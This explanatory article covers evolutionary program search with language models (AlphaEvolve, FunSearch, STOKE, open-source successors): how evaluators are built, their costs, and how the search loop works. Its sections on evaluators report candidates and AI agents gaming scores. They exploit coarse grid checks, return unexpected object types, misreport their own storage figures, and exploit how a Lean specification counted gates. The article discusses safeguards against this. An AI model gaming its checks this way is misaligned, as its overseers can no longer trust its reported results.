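# Evolutionary search with language models for faster algorithms and AI training infrastructure

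## What the search is and where it came from

Evolutionary search with language models is a method for improving computer programs automatically. A person supplies a seed program, which works but is not yet fast or good, and an evaluator, a second program that runs any version of the seed and returns a score. A language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next) proposes edits to the seed. The evaluator scores each edited version, and the system keeps the best ones as starting points for the next edits.

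*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the white paper on Google DeepMind's system of that name, describes a run of this kind. The seed was a standard routine for finding ways to multiply two small matrices with as few multiplications as possible. It starts from random numbers and gradually adjusts them to reduce an error. The evaluator ran each edited routine from several random starting points and returned the smallest number of multiplications it reached, along with the share of starts that reached it. In fifteen edits, the language model rewrote the rule for adjusting the numbers, the choice of starting values and the routine's definition of error. It could not rewrite the evaluator, which is outside the blocks of code that the user marks as editable. The final routine found several methods that use fewer multiplications than any previously known.

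Much of the interest in the method comes from its use on AI infrastructure. Large models run on accelerator chips, which carry out many arithmetic operations at once. The common kinds are the GPU (graphics processing unit) and Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit). A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix product, on one of these chips. Training a model calls the same kernels repeatedly, so a modest speedup in one of them adds up. Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel used in training Gemini, its family of language models. Since Gemini models also write AlphaEvolve's edits, Gemini has in effect helped to speed up its own training.

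A candidate is a program that the language model proposes and the system sends to an evaluator for scoring. How much a high score proves depends on the evaluator. An exact check is an evaluator that tests the wanted property directly, without sampling error or a proxy measure, so any candidate that passes has that property. For example, if the task is to find a list of vectors in which no three sum to zero, a program can verify the list by checking every triple. Running a sorting routine on a thousand random lists gives only partial evidence that it works, because it may still fail on another list.

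A proxy score is a number measured in place of the thing one cares about. When Google's engineers searched for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, their evaluator ran each candidate in a simulator on records of past workloads. The engineers wanted more usable capacity in real data centres, and they had to measure the real machines after deployment to learn whether the simulated gain held.

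### Random edits and exhaustive search

People were evolving programs against a score long before language models existed. *Genetic Programming* (Koza, 1997) describes the classical procedure, which begins with thousands or millions of random programs. The computer runs each one, measures its fitness, and picks parents with a probability that depends on fitness. New programs then come mainly from crossover, which swaps randomly chosen parts of two parents. For example, crossing 0.234Z + (X − 0.789) with ZY × (Y + 0.314Z) might swap 0.234Z and Y + 0.314Z, giving (Y + 0.314Z) + (X − 0.789) and ZY × 0.234Z. The other source is mutation, which replaces a random piece of one program with a new, randomly generated piece.

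People wrote these operations in advance, and they don't depend on what a program is for. The user also has to list every function and variable a program may use, and choose them so that any combination will run. Division, for instance, needs a version that returns a harmless value when the divisor is zero.

A separate line of work, superoptimization, looked for the best possible version of a very short piece of machine code. Cox (2008) explains in *Superoptimizer* that Massalin's original 1987 superoptimizer tried every sequence of instructions up to a given length, rather than mutating candidates, and kept those that gave the right answers on its tests. A sequence that passed was usually correct, but the tests could not guarantee it, so a person had to check. The approach was also limited to short sequences. Massalin reached 12 instructions, and only by restricting the search to between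 10 and 15 kinds of instruction, while a modern 64-bit x86 processor has nearly 400.

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on trying everything and used random edits instead. Their program, STOKE, changes a sequence of instructions at random and computes a cost

c = eq + perf,

where eq measures how far the new sequence departs from the behaviour of the original (zero means that they are equivalent) and perf measures how slow it is. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. In the simplest version of the rule, it accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a constant, and these occasional steps backwards let it escape from dead ends.

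Computing eq exactly was too slow. A symbolic validator could prove two sequences equivalent, but it completed well under 100 proofs a second, and the search needed to test far more candidates than that. STOKE therefore ran each candidate on test inputs and counted the wrong bits in the output, which also gave partial credit to code that was almost right. It sent only the most promising candidates to the validator. On a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL, STOKE produced code 1.6 times faster than the gcc compiler's at full optimisation, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. It could handle only code without loops.

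### From a specialised player to a general editor

In October 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, which replaced random moves with learned ones. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for multiplication methods into a game for one player. The game starts from a tensor, a three-dimensional table of numbers, that represents matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts one simple piece from the table and adds one multiplication to the finished method. The player learns by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and loses one point per move. If every entry reaches zero, the moves add up to a correct method, so the game checks correctness exactly.

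AlphaTensor was good at this game but was built only to play it. Most of the interesting cases had more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn, so it needed artificial practice problems and a neural network designed for tensors. The approach extends to other operations that a tensor can describe, but not to scheduling rules or ordinary software.

A language model offers a more general source of edits. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, June 2022) replaced the random mutations of genetic programming with edits from a language model. The model had learned from changes that programmers recorded on the code-hosting site GitHub, and it predicts a change from a file and a short description of the change. In one experiment, the team planted up to five bugs in a small function that reports whether the number of ones among four bits is odd, and allowed a single edit to repair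 it. Random mutation succeeded exponentially less often as the number of bugs increased, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials, while the language model could still repair the function.

Four of the five bugs were misnamed variables, a mistake common enough in real code that the test probably overstates the ability of a model trained on GitHub. But the repair requires several matching changes at once, which is where random edits fail. The paper's main experiment was more demanding. Starting from one mediocre, hand-designed example, the search generated hundreds of thousands of working Python programs for simulated walking robots, a domain that was not in the model's training data.

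### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, applied language-model edits to open problems in mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) targets problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. Its main example is the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest possible set of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, such that no three different vectors sum to zero, in arithmetic where 3 counts as 0. For n = 8 there are around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to check by brute force.

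The team wrote a fixed program skeleton that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that breaks no rule. The language model rewrote only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first returned a constant. The search found a function that builds a set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Because the result was a short program rather than a list of vectors, the researchers could read it, notice its symmetries and work out an explicit construction by hand.

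FunSearch relied on a large number of samples, on the order of a million, which it drew from a fast model rather than a strong one. It typically ran 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. The choice of model made little difference to the results.

AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. Novikov and colleagues compare it with FunSearch along these lines:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
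| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | the strongest available, with a clear benefit |
| Material in the prompt | earlier solutions only | earlier solutions, background and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

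The drop in the number of samples matters most for engineering because it determines how much compute each evaluation can use. If FunSearch had used its full 20 minutes on each of a million candidates, the search would have taken about three months with 150 evaluators running in parallel. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible for AlphaEvolve to spend on the order of 100 compute-hours on a single candidate. A thousand candidates would then take 100,000 compute-hours, which is large but feasible, whereas a million would take 100 million. AlphaEvolve's evaluators can therefore train a small model or time a kernel on the chip that will run it, while FunSearch was limited to quick calculations.

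When the search can evolve whole files, the user no longer has to know beforehand which function matters most. With FunSearch, the user had to guess that function and write the rest of the program around it. In the matrix run, the useful edits were spread across the optimiser, the starting values and the error function, so a search confined to any one of them would have missed the rest.

The developers made this comparison themselves, and it describes typical use of each system rather than results on the same problems. Both the language models and the software around them improved between 2023 and 2025, so the table doesn't show how much each reduced the number of samples needed. Like FunSearch, AlphaEvolve only works on problems where solutions can be scored automatically, and Novikov and colleagues place tasks that require manual experiments outside its scope.

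### Open versions and general release

At first, few people outside Google could run AlphaEvolve. In its launch announcement of May 14, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind promised only an early-access programme for selected academics. The white paper outlined the system but, as *GigaEvo* (2025) points out, left many design choices unspecified.

Other programmers filled the gaps with open-source versions. OpenEvolve, which appeared the same year, has become a base for further research, including *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which looks for matrices with as many ones as possible that avoid certain patterns. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) appeared in September and is designed to use fewer samples. *CodeEvolve* (2025) came a month later and works with smaller open-weight models, which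 anyone can download and run. GigaEvo followed in November, from a Moscow institute and the Russian bank Sber. Its stated purpose was to test whether a different implementation could reproduce AlphaEvolve's published results. Unlike a closed service, these versions let outsiders change one part of the method at a time.

Google began selling access to AlphaEvolve in stages. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for cloud customers on December 9, 2025. In May 2026 Google introduced Computational Discovery, an experimental tool for scientists that Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) describes as partly built with AlphaEvolve. On July 9, 2026, Google made the service generally available to any customer with a seed program and an evaluator (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with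 AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

In the commercial version, Google's service generates the candidates, and the customer's own machines run the evaluator and send back the scores. The customer can keep the evaluator and its data in-house but still has to give Google the code that is open to edits. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) is therefore only partly right to present this as an answer for companies with code they cannot share.

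The runs in Google's announcement are small compared with FunSearch's. The Dutch retailer Coolblue improved a demand forecast in about 200 iterations. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, sped up the training of a machine-learning model by going through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. All the performance figures in the announcement come from Google or its customers, and InfoQ notes that it includes no independent benchmarks or prices.

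## Writing an evaluator that is cheap and exact

The seed program for a search can be crude, although Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* rules out incomplete code and plain-language requests. The evaluator is harder to write because the user has to reduce a goal to numbers. In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator is usually a Python function, and higher scores are better. It can be very short for a mathematical problem. For example, if the goal is to find a large graph with a certain property, the function runs the candidate program to generate a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size.

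The search favours whatever the function rewards, including things the user never intended. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Let the Barbarians In* that "generated solutions are only as strong as their evaluators" after running three open-source search systems on ten problems in networking, databases and cloud computing.

### Cost per candidate

Suppose a team has $10,000 and a compute-hour costs one dollar. If evaluation were the only expense, the team could evaluate 36 million candidates at one compute-second each, but only 100 at 100 compute-hours each. The language model's proposals also cost money. In six of Cheng and colleagues' ten case studies, a run of 100 iterations cost at most $15, or up to 15 cents per iteration. The last column adds 15 cents per candidate.

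| Evaluation time per candidate | Candidates for $10,000, evaluation only | Candidates for $10,000, with proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 36,000,000 | about 66,500 |
| 1 minute | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 compute-hours | 100 | just under 100 |

At these prices, cutting an evaluation from a minute to a second hardly lowers the total cost, because most of it is the model's fees. When each evaluation takes 100 compute-hours, evaluation is almost the whole cost, and a hundred candidates may be too few. Cheng and colleagues improved on the published design in most of their cases with 100 iterations, but AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples, and *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) puts a run at tens of thousands of model calls.

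When a candidate solution can be checked very quickly, the evaluator has time to run a search that tries many of them. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, and usually had it evolve programs that search for a solution rather than programs that build one directly. The evaluator runs each search program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and returns the score of the best object the program finds. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of fast trials. On an easy problem, the model calls needed to beat the best published bound cost only a few dollars.

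For slow evaluations, the usual remedy is a cascade, a series of tests of increasing difficulty. A candidate goes on to the next test only if it has done well enough on the earlier ones. Suppose a one-minute test removes 95% of candidates and the rest go on to a 100-hour test. The average evaluation then takes

1/60 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 5 hours,

and the same $10,000 buys about 1,900 candidates instead of 100. GEPA, one of the systems that Cheng and colleagues tested, has a simple cascade of two stages: a new candidate must show an improvement on a small batch of cases before it runs on the full set.

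Every candidate that survives a cascade's early tests must still pass the final check, so the cascade doesn't weaken it. But an early test may reject a candidate that would have done well in later ones. Cascades therefore suit problems where performance on small cases predicts performance on large ones. They work less well for a caching rule whose benefits appear only after hours of traffic.

### Exactness and noise

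An evaluator that seems exact may accept methods that are only approximately correct. AlphaEvolve's matrix routine, for example, works with decimals and might end with an entry of 0.4998 where a correct method needs 0.5. Even that small an error makes the products wrong, so Novikov and colleagues had the evaluator round every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer and then check that the rounded method reproduces matrix multiplication exactly.

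Continuous problems are harder to check exactly. Georgiev and colleagues found that the search exploited evaluators that checked a condition on a whole range, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at a finite set of points. A function can be positive at every grid point and still be negative between them. Sometimes a stricter test at the grid points can rule this out. If the grid points are a distance h apart, no point in the range is more than h/2 from one of them. If the function's slope also never exceeds L in absolute value, the function can drop by at most Lh/2 over that distance, so requiring it to be at least Lh/2 at every grid point guarantees that it is never negative.

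Even a measurement of the right thing can be noisy. The running time of a kernel, for example, differs slightly each time it runs. Averaging n independent runs divides the random error by √n, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. If the noise is larger than the improvements available, the search will tend to keep candidates that scored well by chance. Candidates that use random numbers also need repeated runs, which is one reason the matrix evaluator started each routine from several random points.

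### Partial credit

A search needs a score that separates near misses from hopeless attempts. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, the goal is to find a set of cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders rises as two of them move closer together, whereas the number of touching cylinders stays the same until they meet. Using the distance-based score made the search faster and more successful.

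*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) as possible. The score counted hyperplanes, so it improved only when the search removed a whole one, and the run stalled. AlphaEvolve's developers suggested allowing incomplete solutions, with a high penalty for each missed edge. With a penalty of 2, for instance, a complete set of six hyperplanes scores −6. A set of five scores −25 if it misses ten edges, −7 if it misses one, and −5 if it is complete. The score now improves as a set of five misses fewer edges, so the search can make progress before it finds a complete set.

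The participant reasonably worried that slicing 99% of the edges may be a very different problem from slicing all of them. Partial credit can lead a search towards nearly complete solutions that are impossible to finish. One safeguard is to return a second score that counts only complete solutions, and to judge the run by that score.

Another reason AlphaEvolve accepts several scores at once is that a user may care about more than one measure, such as speed and memory. Novikov and colleagues also report that extra scores often improve the result on the one score that matters. They suggest that programs which do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so showing the language model a mixture of them leads to more varied proposals. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments that removed one component of AlphaEvolve at a time didn't test removing the extra scores.

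A separate language model can grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as a program's simplicity. The system can then add the grade to the scores or discard candidates that fall short. This works best as a supplement to a strict test of correctness, because the model's grade is a proxy and can be wrong in ways that a search will find. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap models among the loopholes that their runs exploited.

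### Coverage of real cases

The test cases also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the program. For one kernel used in training Gemini, Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed. They used half of the shapes in the evaluator and kept the other half as a held-out test, which the search never scored candidates on. A candidate that has merely adapted to the first half will do worse on the second.

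A held-out test can't reveal a flaw shared by the search cases and the held-out cases, which matters most when the evaluator is a simulator. Researchers who work on computer systems often have little choice but to use one. Cheng and colleagues note that a real system may have too much code for a language model to handle at once, and that a simulator can run orders of magnitude faster. But *SIRIS* (2026), a paper on simulation errors in this kind of research, points out that the simulator's results also determine which designs the search explores next. If the simulator leaves out network delays, the search may use its whole budget on designs that work only without them. More simulated cases won't help, so researchers have to compare the simulator with the real system, ideally before the search as well as after it.

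Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they want a construction that works for infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small Kakeya sets (sets of points that contain a line in every direction) in number systems based on a prime p. They wanted one construction that works for a whole family of primes, so the evaluator ran each candidate on many large primes and averaged the normalised sizes. Each size is exact, but showing that the pattern holds for the rest of the family took a proof, because no number of tested primes could establish it.

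### Limiting what a candidate can change

Sometimes the search can be limited to editing a part of the program that cannot make the answer wrong, so the evaluator doesn't need to check correctness. Engineers call such a program correct by construction. In FunSearch's cap set program, the search edited only the priority function, and even a bad priority function produced a valid set.

Google's engineers used the same idea for assigning jobs to machines. Their existing scheduler first finds the machines that can run a job, and the candidate only ranks them. A poor ranking wastes capacity but can't send a job to a machine that lacks room for it. For the training kernel, the candidate chooses the block sizes the kernel uses to divide a matrix product, and the arithmetic stays the same. In both cases, the evaluator only had to measure performance.

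Restricting the edits makes the search smaller, so a search over block sizes will miss the best improvement if it lies in the kernel's arithmetic. When Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve edit the low-level code of another kernel, they had to compare each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then had to confirm that the final version was correct for all inputs. Restricting the edits makes sense when experts already know where there is room for improvement and a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

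Limiting the editable code also protects the evaluator, but a candidate can still influence its score through what it returns. Bäuerle and colleagues mention candidates that received high scores for returning an unexpected type of object. This is evaluator exploitation, in which a candidate scores well through a flaw in the evaluator rather than by doing the task. In *Vulcan* (2025), an evaluator for caching rules used each candidate's own figure for how much extra data it stored, and all fifty figures were too low. A sounder evaluator would have measured the storage directly. As a further precaution, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a second agent read every candidate that passes, and bars those suspected of exploitation from becoming parents.

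### Formal proof as the check

In a formal language such as Lean, a small trusted program checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions and axioms. If the language model has to supply such a proof with each candidate, the evaluator can be exact even for claims about infinitely many inputs.

In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues used this approach at Google in November 2026 to look for quantum computer programs that need fewer resources. No existing quantum computer is large enough to run most of these programs, and ordinary computers can simulate only small or specially restricted ones, so the team could not score candidates by running them.

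The researchers wrote a Lean file for each problem, specifying what the program must do, how much error it may make and how to count the resources it uses. The file had blanks for the program, its resource count and two proofs, one that the program is correct and one that it uses no more resources than claimed. Teams of agents based on Gemini 4 filled in the blanks. The agents chose their own methods, so the search was less constrained than AlphaEvolve's loop. For most of the problems, the score was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, an operation that takes a lot of resources on error-corrected machines.

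Because the agents could edit files in their own workspace, a separate verifier replayed each submission in a clean environment. It accepted a submission only under these conditions:

- The theorems, and every definition they depend on, matched the frozen specification.
- The proofs left no blanks and used only Lean's standard axioms.
- The proved cost agreed with the claimed cost.

The accepted programs reduced the computing resources needed for a fusion research simulation by a factor of 11.8, for a simulation of a light-driven chemical process by 8.22, and for a calculation on an enzyme that breaks down medicines by 2.49. The resources needed to compute arcsine fell by a factor of more than 290.

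Arcsine was the only problem that also had a fast test. The agents first used only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate, so they could check a candidate in seconds. This stage reduced the cost from more than 1.08 × 10⁸ to 4.15 × 10⁵, a factor of about 260. They then dropped the restriction and relied on proof, which reduced the cost by a further 11%. The largest improvement in the paper therefore came mostly from the stage with the fast test. The fusion and chemistry results are better evidence for formal proof, because there the agents used rough estimates to decide what to try but needed a proof for a result to count.

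A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may differ from what the researchers meant. Some agents exploited how a specification counted Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive compound operation, and lowered their score without improving the circuit. The researchers had to revise the specification. They also made one specification stricter than the science required. To match earlier work, it required the simulation of the light-driven process to be correct on all input states, including states that cannot occur in nature, which may have excluded more efficient programs. Still, people had to review only the specification, not the candidates, which is much less work when programs and proofs are long.

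Formal proof also needs groundwork. Shirobokov and colleagues first had to build a Lean library for reasoning about quantum programs. In the 2025 Kakeya work, DeepMind's proving system AlphaProof formalised a proof for one of the three-dimensional constructions, but the four-dimensional proofs were too hard for it, so the authors checked them by hand. A year later, agents were proving the correctness of programs that use more than 4,000 qubits. Proof is quickly becoming a practical check for more tasks.

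### The human work of specification

Bäuerle and colleagues studied how people arrive at a usable evaluator. They first spent nine months developing an interface for AlphaEvolve with mathematicians and machine-learning researchers at Google. These experts usually started with a clear mathematical goal, but put considerable effort over "many months" into finding the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. One example is the kissing number problem, where the goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Asking for a time-limited search that improved the points and the search method together worked better than asking directly for an arrangement of points.

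The team then built what the experts had learned into an assistant that drafts the problem description, seed and evaluator. It also added a test stage, in which users run the seed and evaluator before starting a full search, and a second agent that looks for known loopholes. Eleven outside mathematicians used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 210 each. They typically ran more than one experiment on a problem, starting with short runs and correcting the setup before letting a search run for days. Loopholes still appeared often, and one participant said that closing them "takes a lot of effort".

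Georgiev and colleagues report a much lower figure, with preparation taking up to a few hours per problem on average. The two accounts are probably compatible, because the months went into learning what kinds of setup work, and much of that knowledge carries over to the next problem. Georgiev and colleagues say that they improved with practice, and that experts in a problem's subject always got much better results than other users. Neither paper measures the hours systematically. The outside mathematicians could reach AlphaEvolve's developers on a shared channel and had no strict limits on computing, so a team working alone would probably find the work harder.

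### A checklist

These questions apply to any task that someone proposes to give to such a search:

- Cost: can the budget pay for at least hundreds of evaluations, and preferably thousands?
- Exactness: does a pass prove the wanted property? If the score is a proxy or rests on a sample, who will check the real thing, and how?
- Noise: how much does the score change when the same candidate runs again, compared with the gains the team hopes to find?
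- Partial credit: does the score rise as a candidate gets closer to a solution?
- Coverage: do the test cases match real use, and has the team kept some of them out of the search?
- Tampering: can a candidate change the evaluator, or supply any number that goes into its own score?
- Specification: has someone who knows the subject read the evaluator and looked for ways to score well without doing the task?

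## Running the search

Once a user has a seed program and an evaluator, the search can run without a person. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's loop in a few lines of code, which come down to this:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    choose a parent and some example programs from the database
    build a prompt from these programs and their scores
    ask a language model for an edit to the parent
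    apply the edit to get a new candidate
    run the evaluator on the candidate
    store the candidate and its scores in the database
```

The parent is the program that the model has to improve. The examples are other stored programs, which may contain ideas worth borrowing.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate one turn of the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an example program with an accuracy of 79.6% and a parent with 86.2%, and asks for a new idea to improve the parent. The model replies that the parent's neural network is too small and gives two edits. One increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six. The other changes the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network during training:

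```
search:   return optax.adam(learning_rate)
replace:  return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

The system finds the first line in the parent and replaces it with the second. The model writes only the parts that change, so its replies stay short even when the program is hundreds of lines long. The search text has to match the parent exactly, and models sometimes get it wrong. When an edit is invalid, *ShinkaEvolve* prompts the model for another and includes an explanation of the error. For very short programs, AlphaEvolve can have the model write the whole block of code instead.

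AlphaEvolve runs many turns of the loop at the same time so slow evaluations don't hold up the rest, but candidates in progress at the same time can't build on one another's results. When Georgiev and colleagues compared 2 parallel threads with 20 on one problem, the runs with 20 beat the best published bound much sooner but needed more model calls in total.

### The code open to change

Marking the editable blocks takes only a comment line before and after each one. It is harder to decide what the code in them should do. Take the problem of packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The search could evolve any of these:

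- the answer itself, as a list of 26 positions and radii
- a function that constructs the answer, for example by placing the circles in rings
- a search procedure that looks for the answer within a time limit, for example by adjusting a rough arrangement numerically

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) started from a function that scored 0.96 by placing the circles in rings. The best program it found is a search procedure that sets up a hexagonal arrangement and passes it to a standard numerical optimiser. It reaches 2.63598 in about three seconds, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586.

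Georgiev and colleagues give two reasons for evolving programs that produce an answer instead of evolving the answer directly. The first is that many of the best mathematical objects are regular enough for a short program to describe, while the irregular objects where a direct search gets stuck often are not. The second is that many programs may produce the same best object, which gives the search more ways to reach it. Novikov and colleagues suspect that evolving a function that constructs the answer works better for problems with symmetrical solutions, and that evolving a search procedure works better for other problems.

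AlphaEvolve can also give each new search procedure the best construction found so far, which the procedure then tries to improve. Procedures score well early in a run by making large gains from a random start, and later by making fine adjustments. A chain of programs therefore produces the final construction, and the last program may not be able to reproduce it from scratch. A high score is also weaker evidence of an individual program's quality, because a program that returned the construction it was given would match the best score so far.

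This tradeoff is reasonable if the user only wants the construction. If the user wants a rule that works for every problem size, as in the Kakeya work, the search has to evolve a function that constructs the answer. Georgiev and colleagues got more general programs when they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier best solutions only for small sizes.

### What goes into the prompt

Besides the programs and their scores, the prompt can include equations, papers and advice from the user. A small hint can make a large difference. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, in a plane with q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out at most on the order of q log q points. The researchers then added to the prompt that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large, without saying how to build one. AlphaEvolve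 immediately found sets of roughly that kind, and eventually matched the known result. Nobody knows the right target for an open problem, so results on solved problems may overstate how well a search will do on unsolved ones if the prompt includes the known answer.

The system can also look for background material itself. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran an open-source version of AlphaEvolve on predicting the properties of molecules. After 100 iterations, the score had risen only from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program was a direct child of the seed. Their own system, DeepEvolve, reached 0.815. It searches the web for relevant research before each proposal and gives a debugging agent several attempts to repair code that crashes.

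A score shows which program is better but not why. Evaluators often also produce more informative text, such as compiler errors or a list of failed tests. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds a search around this text. A language model reads the record of a run, identifies what went wrong and writes the lesson into the next version. GEPA mainly evolves the prompts of AI systems, though the paper also tests it on code. Across six tasks, including mathematics and answering questions from several documents, it beat a standard method of training the model by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs. This result supports using written feedback to improve prompts, but it is only indirect evidence that such feedback helps improve programs.

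Other systems keep similar records. ShinkaEvolve regularly has a model summarise which recent ideas worked, and adds the model's recommendations to later prompts. CodeEvolve stores the error logs of failed candidates for the same purpose. When it refines a good program, it also gives the model several of that program's ancestors, which show the changes that led to it.

The instructions in the prompt can evolve too. AlphaEvolve has a model suggest new instructions and keeps them in a separate database. OpenEvolve left this feature out, while CodeEvolve gives each prompt a fitness equal to the highest score of any program it has produced. If one prompt leads to programs that score 0, 0 and 9, and another to programs that score 6, 6 and 6, CodeEvolve ranks the first prompt higher. This makes sense when the goal is a single excellent program, but a prompt can also keep a high rank because of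 one lucky result.

### Fast and strong models

The version of AlphaEvolve described in the 2025 white paper used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, generated most of the proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. Both models are now old, but there is still a trade-off between the number of proposals and their quality.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token (a word or piece of a word) and 30 times less per output token. On an easy problem about inequalities, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it was between 7 and 15 times cheaper overall if the calls were of similar length. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that included a few calls to the cheap model.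 The researchers suggest that the cheap model's ideas were worse on average but more varied.

Users don't have to fix the mixture in advance. ShinkaEvolve treats the choice of model as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm has to learn which of several options pays best while it is using them. It favours models that have done well so far, but continues to try those it has used less. A model's reward for a candidate is

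e^g − 1,

where g is the candidate's improvement over its parent or the seed, whichever scored higher, and is zero if there was no improvement. Before rescaling, a gain of 1 earns about 1.7 and a gain of 2 earns about 6.4. A model that occasionally makes a large advance can therefore outrank one that makes small advances more often.

### Why the database keeps weaker programs

The simplest database would keep only the program with the highest score, but a better approach often scores lower at first. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a task of placing AI models on GPUs. Refining a rule that puts each model on the least busy GPU soon stopped helping, and further progress required treating the task as packing items into bins.

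In this invented example, the least-busy rule scores 70, and tuning can raise it to at most 75. The first packing program scores 55, and three later improvements each add 10. The table compares a search that keeps only the top scorer with one that keeps the best short program and the best long program.

| Step | New candidate | Top scorer only | Best short program | Best long program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
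| Start | least-busy rule, 70 | 70 | 70 | none |
| 1 | first packing program, 55 | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| 2 | tuned least-busy rule, 75 | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| 3 | packing, one improvement, 65 | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| 4 | packing, two improvements, 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 5 | packing, three improvements, 85 | 75 | 75 | 85 |

The search that keeps only the top scorer discards the packing program at step 1. It then has no parent for the candidates in steps 3 to 5, and stays at 75.

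It could still reach 85 if the model wrote the finished packing program in one edit. But if each of the three improvements has an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of making all three at once is one in a thousand, so this would take about 1,000 edits on average. A search that stores the intermediate versions needs about 30 edits to the packing program on average, or 60 in total if it works on the short and long programs equally often. That is far fewer than 1,000, even though half of the edits go to a rule that can't improve further.

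### MAP-Elites

Keeping the best program of each kind is the idea behind MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a few features and divides the range of each into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. For robot designs, the features might be height and weight, and the search would look for the fastest robot in each combination of the two. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

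1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of the design in it.
2. Measure the copy's performance and features, and find the cell where it belongs.
3. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

A copy can land in a different cell from its parent, so the best light robot may descend from a heavy one that a separate search for light robots would have missed.

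The grid protects a new approach only if the features distinguish it from the old one. If the packing program in the example had been as short as the least-busy rule, both would have fallen in the same cell, and the grid would have kept only the least-busy rule. OpenEvolve's features include a program's complexity and how much it differs from other programs. A system can compute these for any task, but two programs of similar length may work quite differently. *SeaEvo* (2026) also stores a description of each program's strategy in ordinary language, partly to detect when a whole family of approaches has stopped improving.

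### Islands

The other common way to protect new approaches is to divide the programs into islands, separate populations that evolve mostly on their own. This works even when no feature distinguishes the approaches. If the best program on one island scores 50, a packing program that scores 55 becomes the leader there, even if programs on other islands score higher.

The system occasionally copies some good programs from one island to another so that useful ideas can spread. ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve never copy an island's single best program, because if it spread everywhere, the islands would soon hold similar programs.

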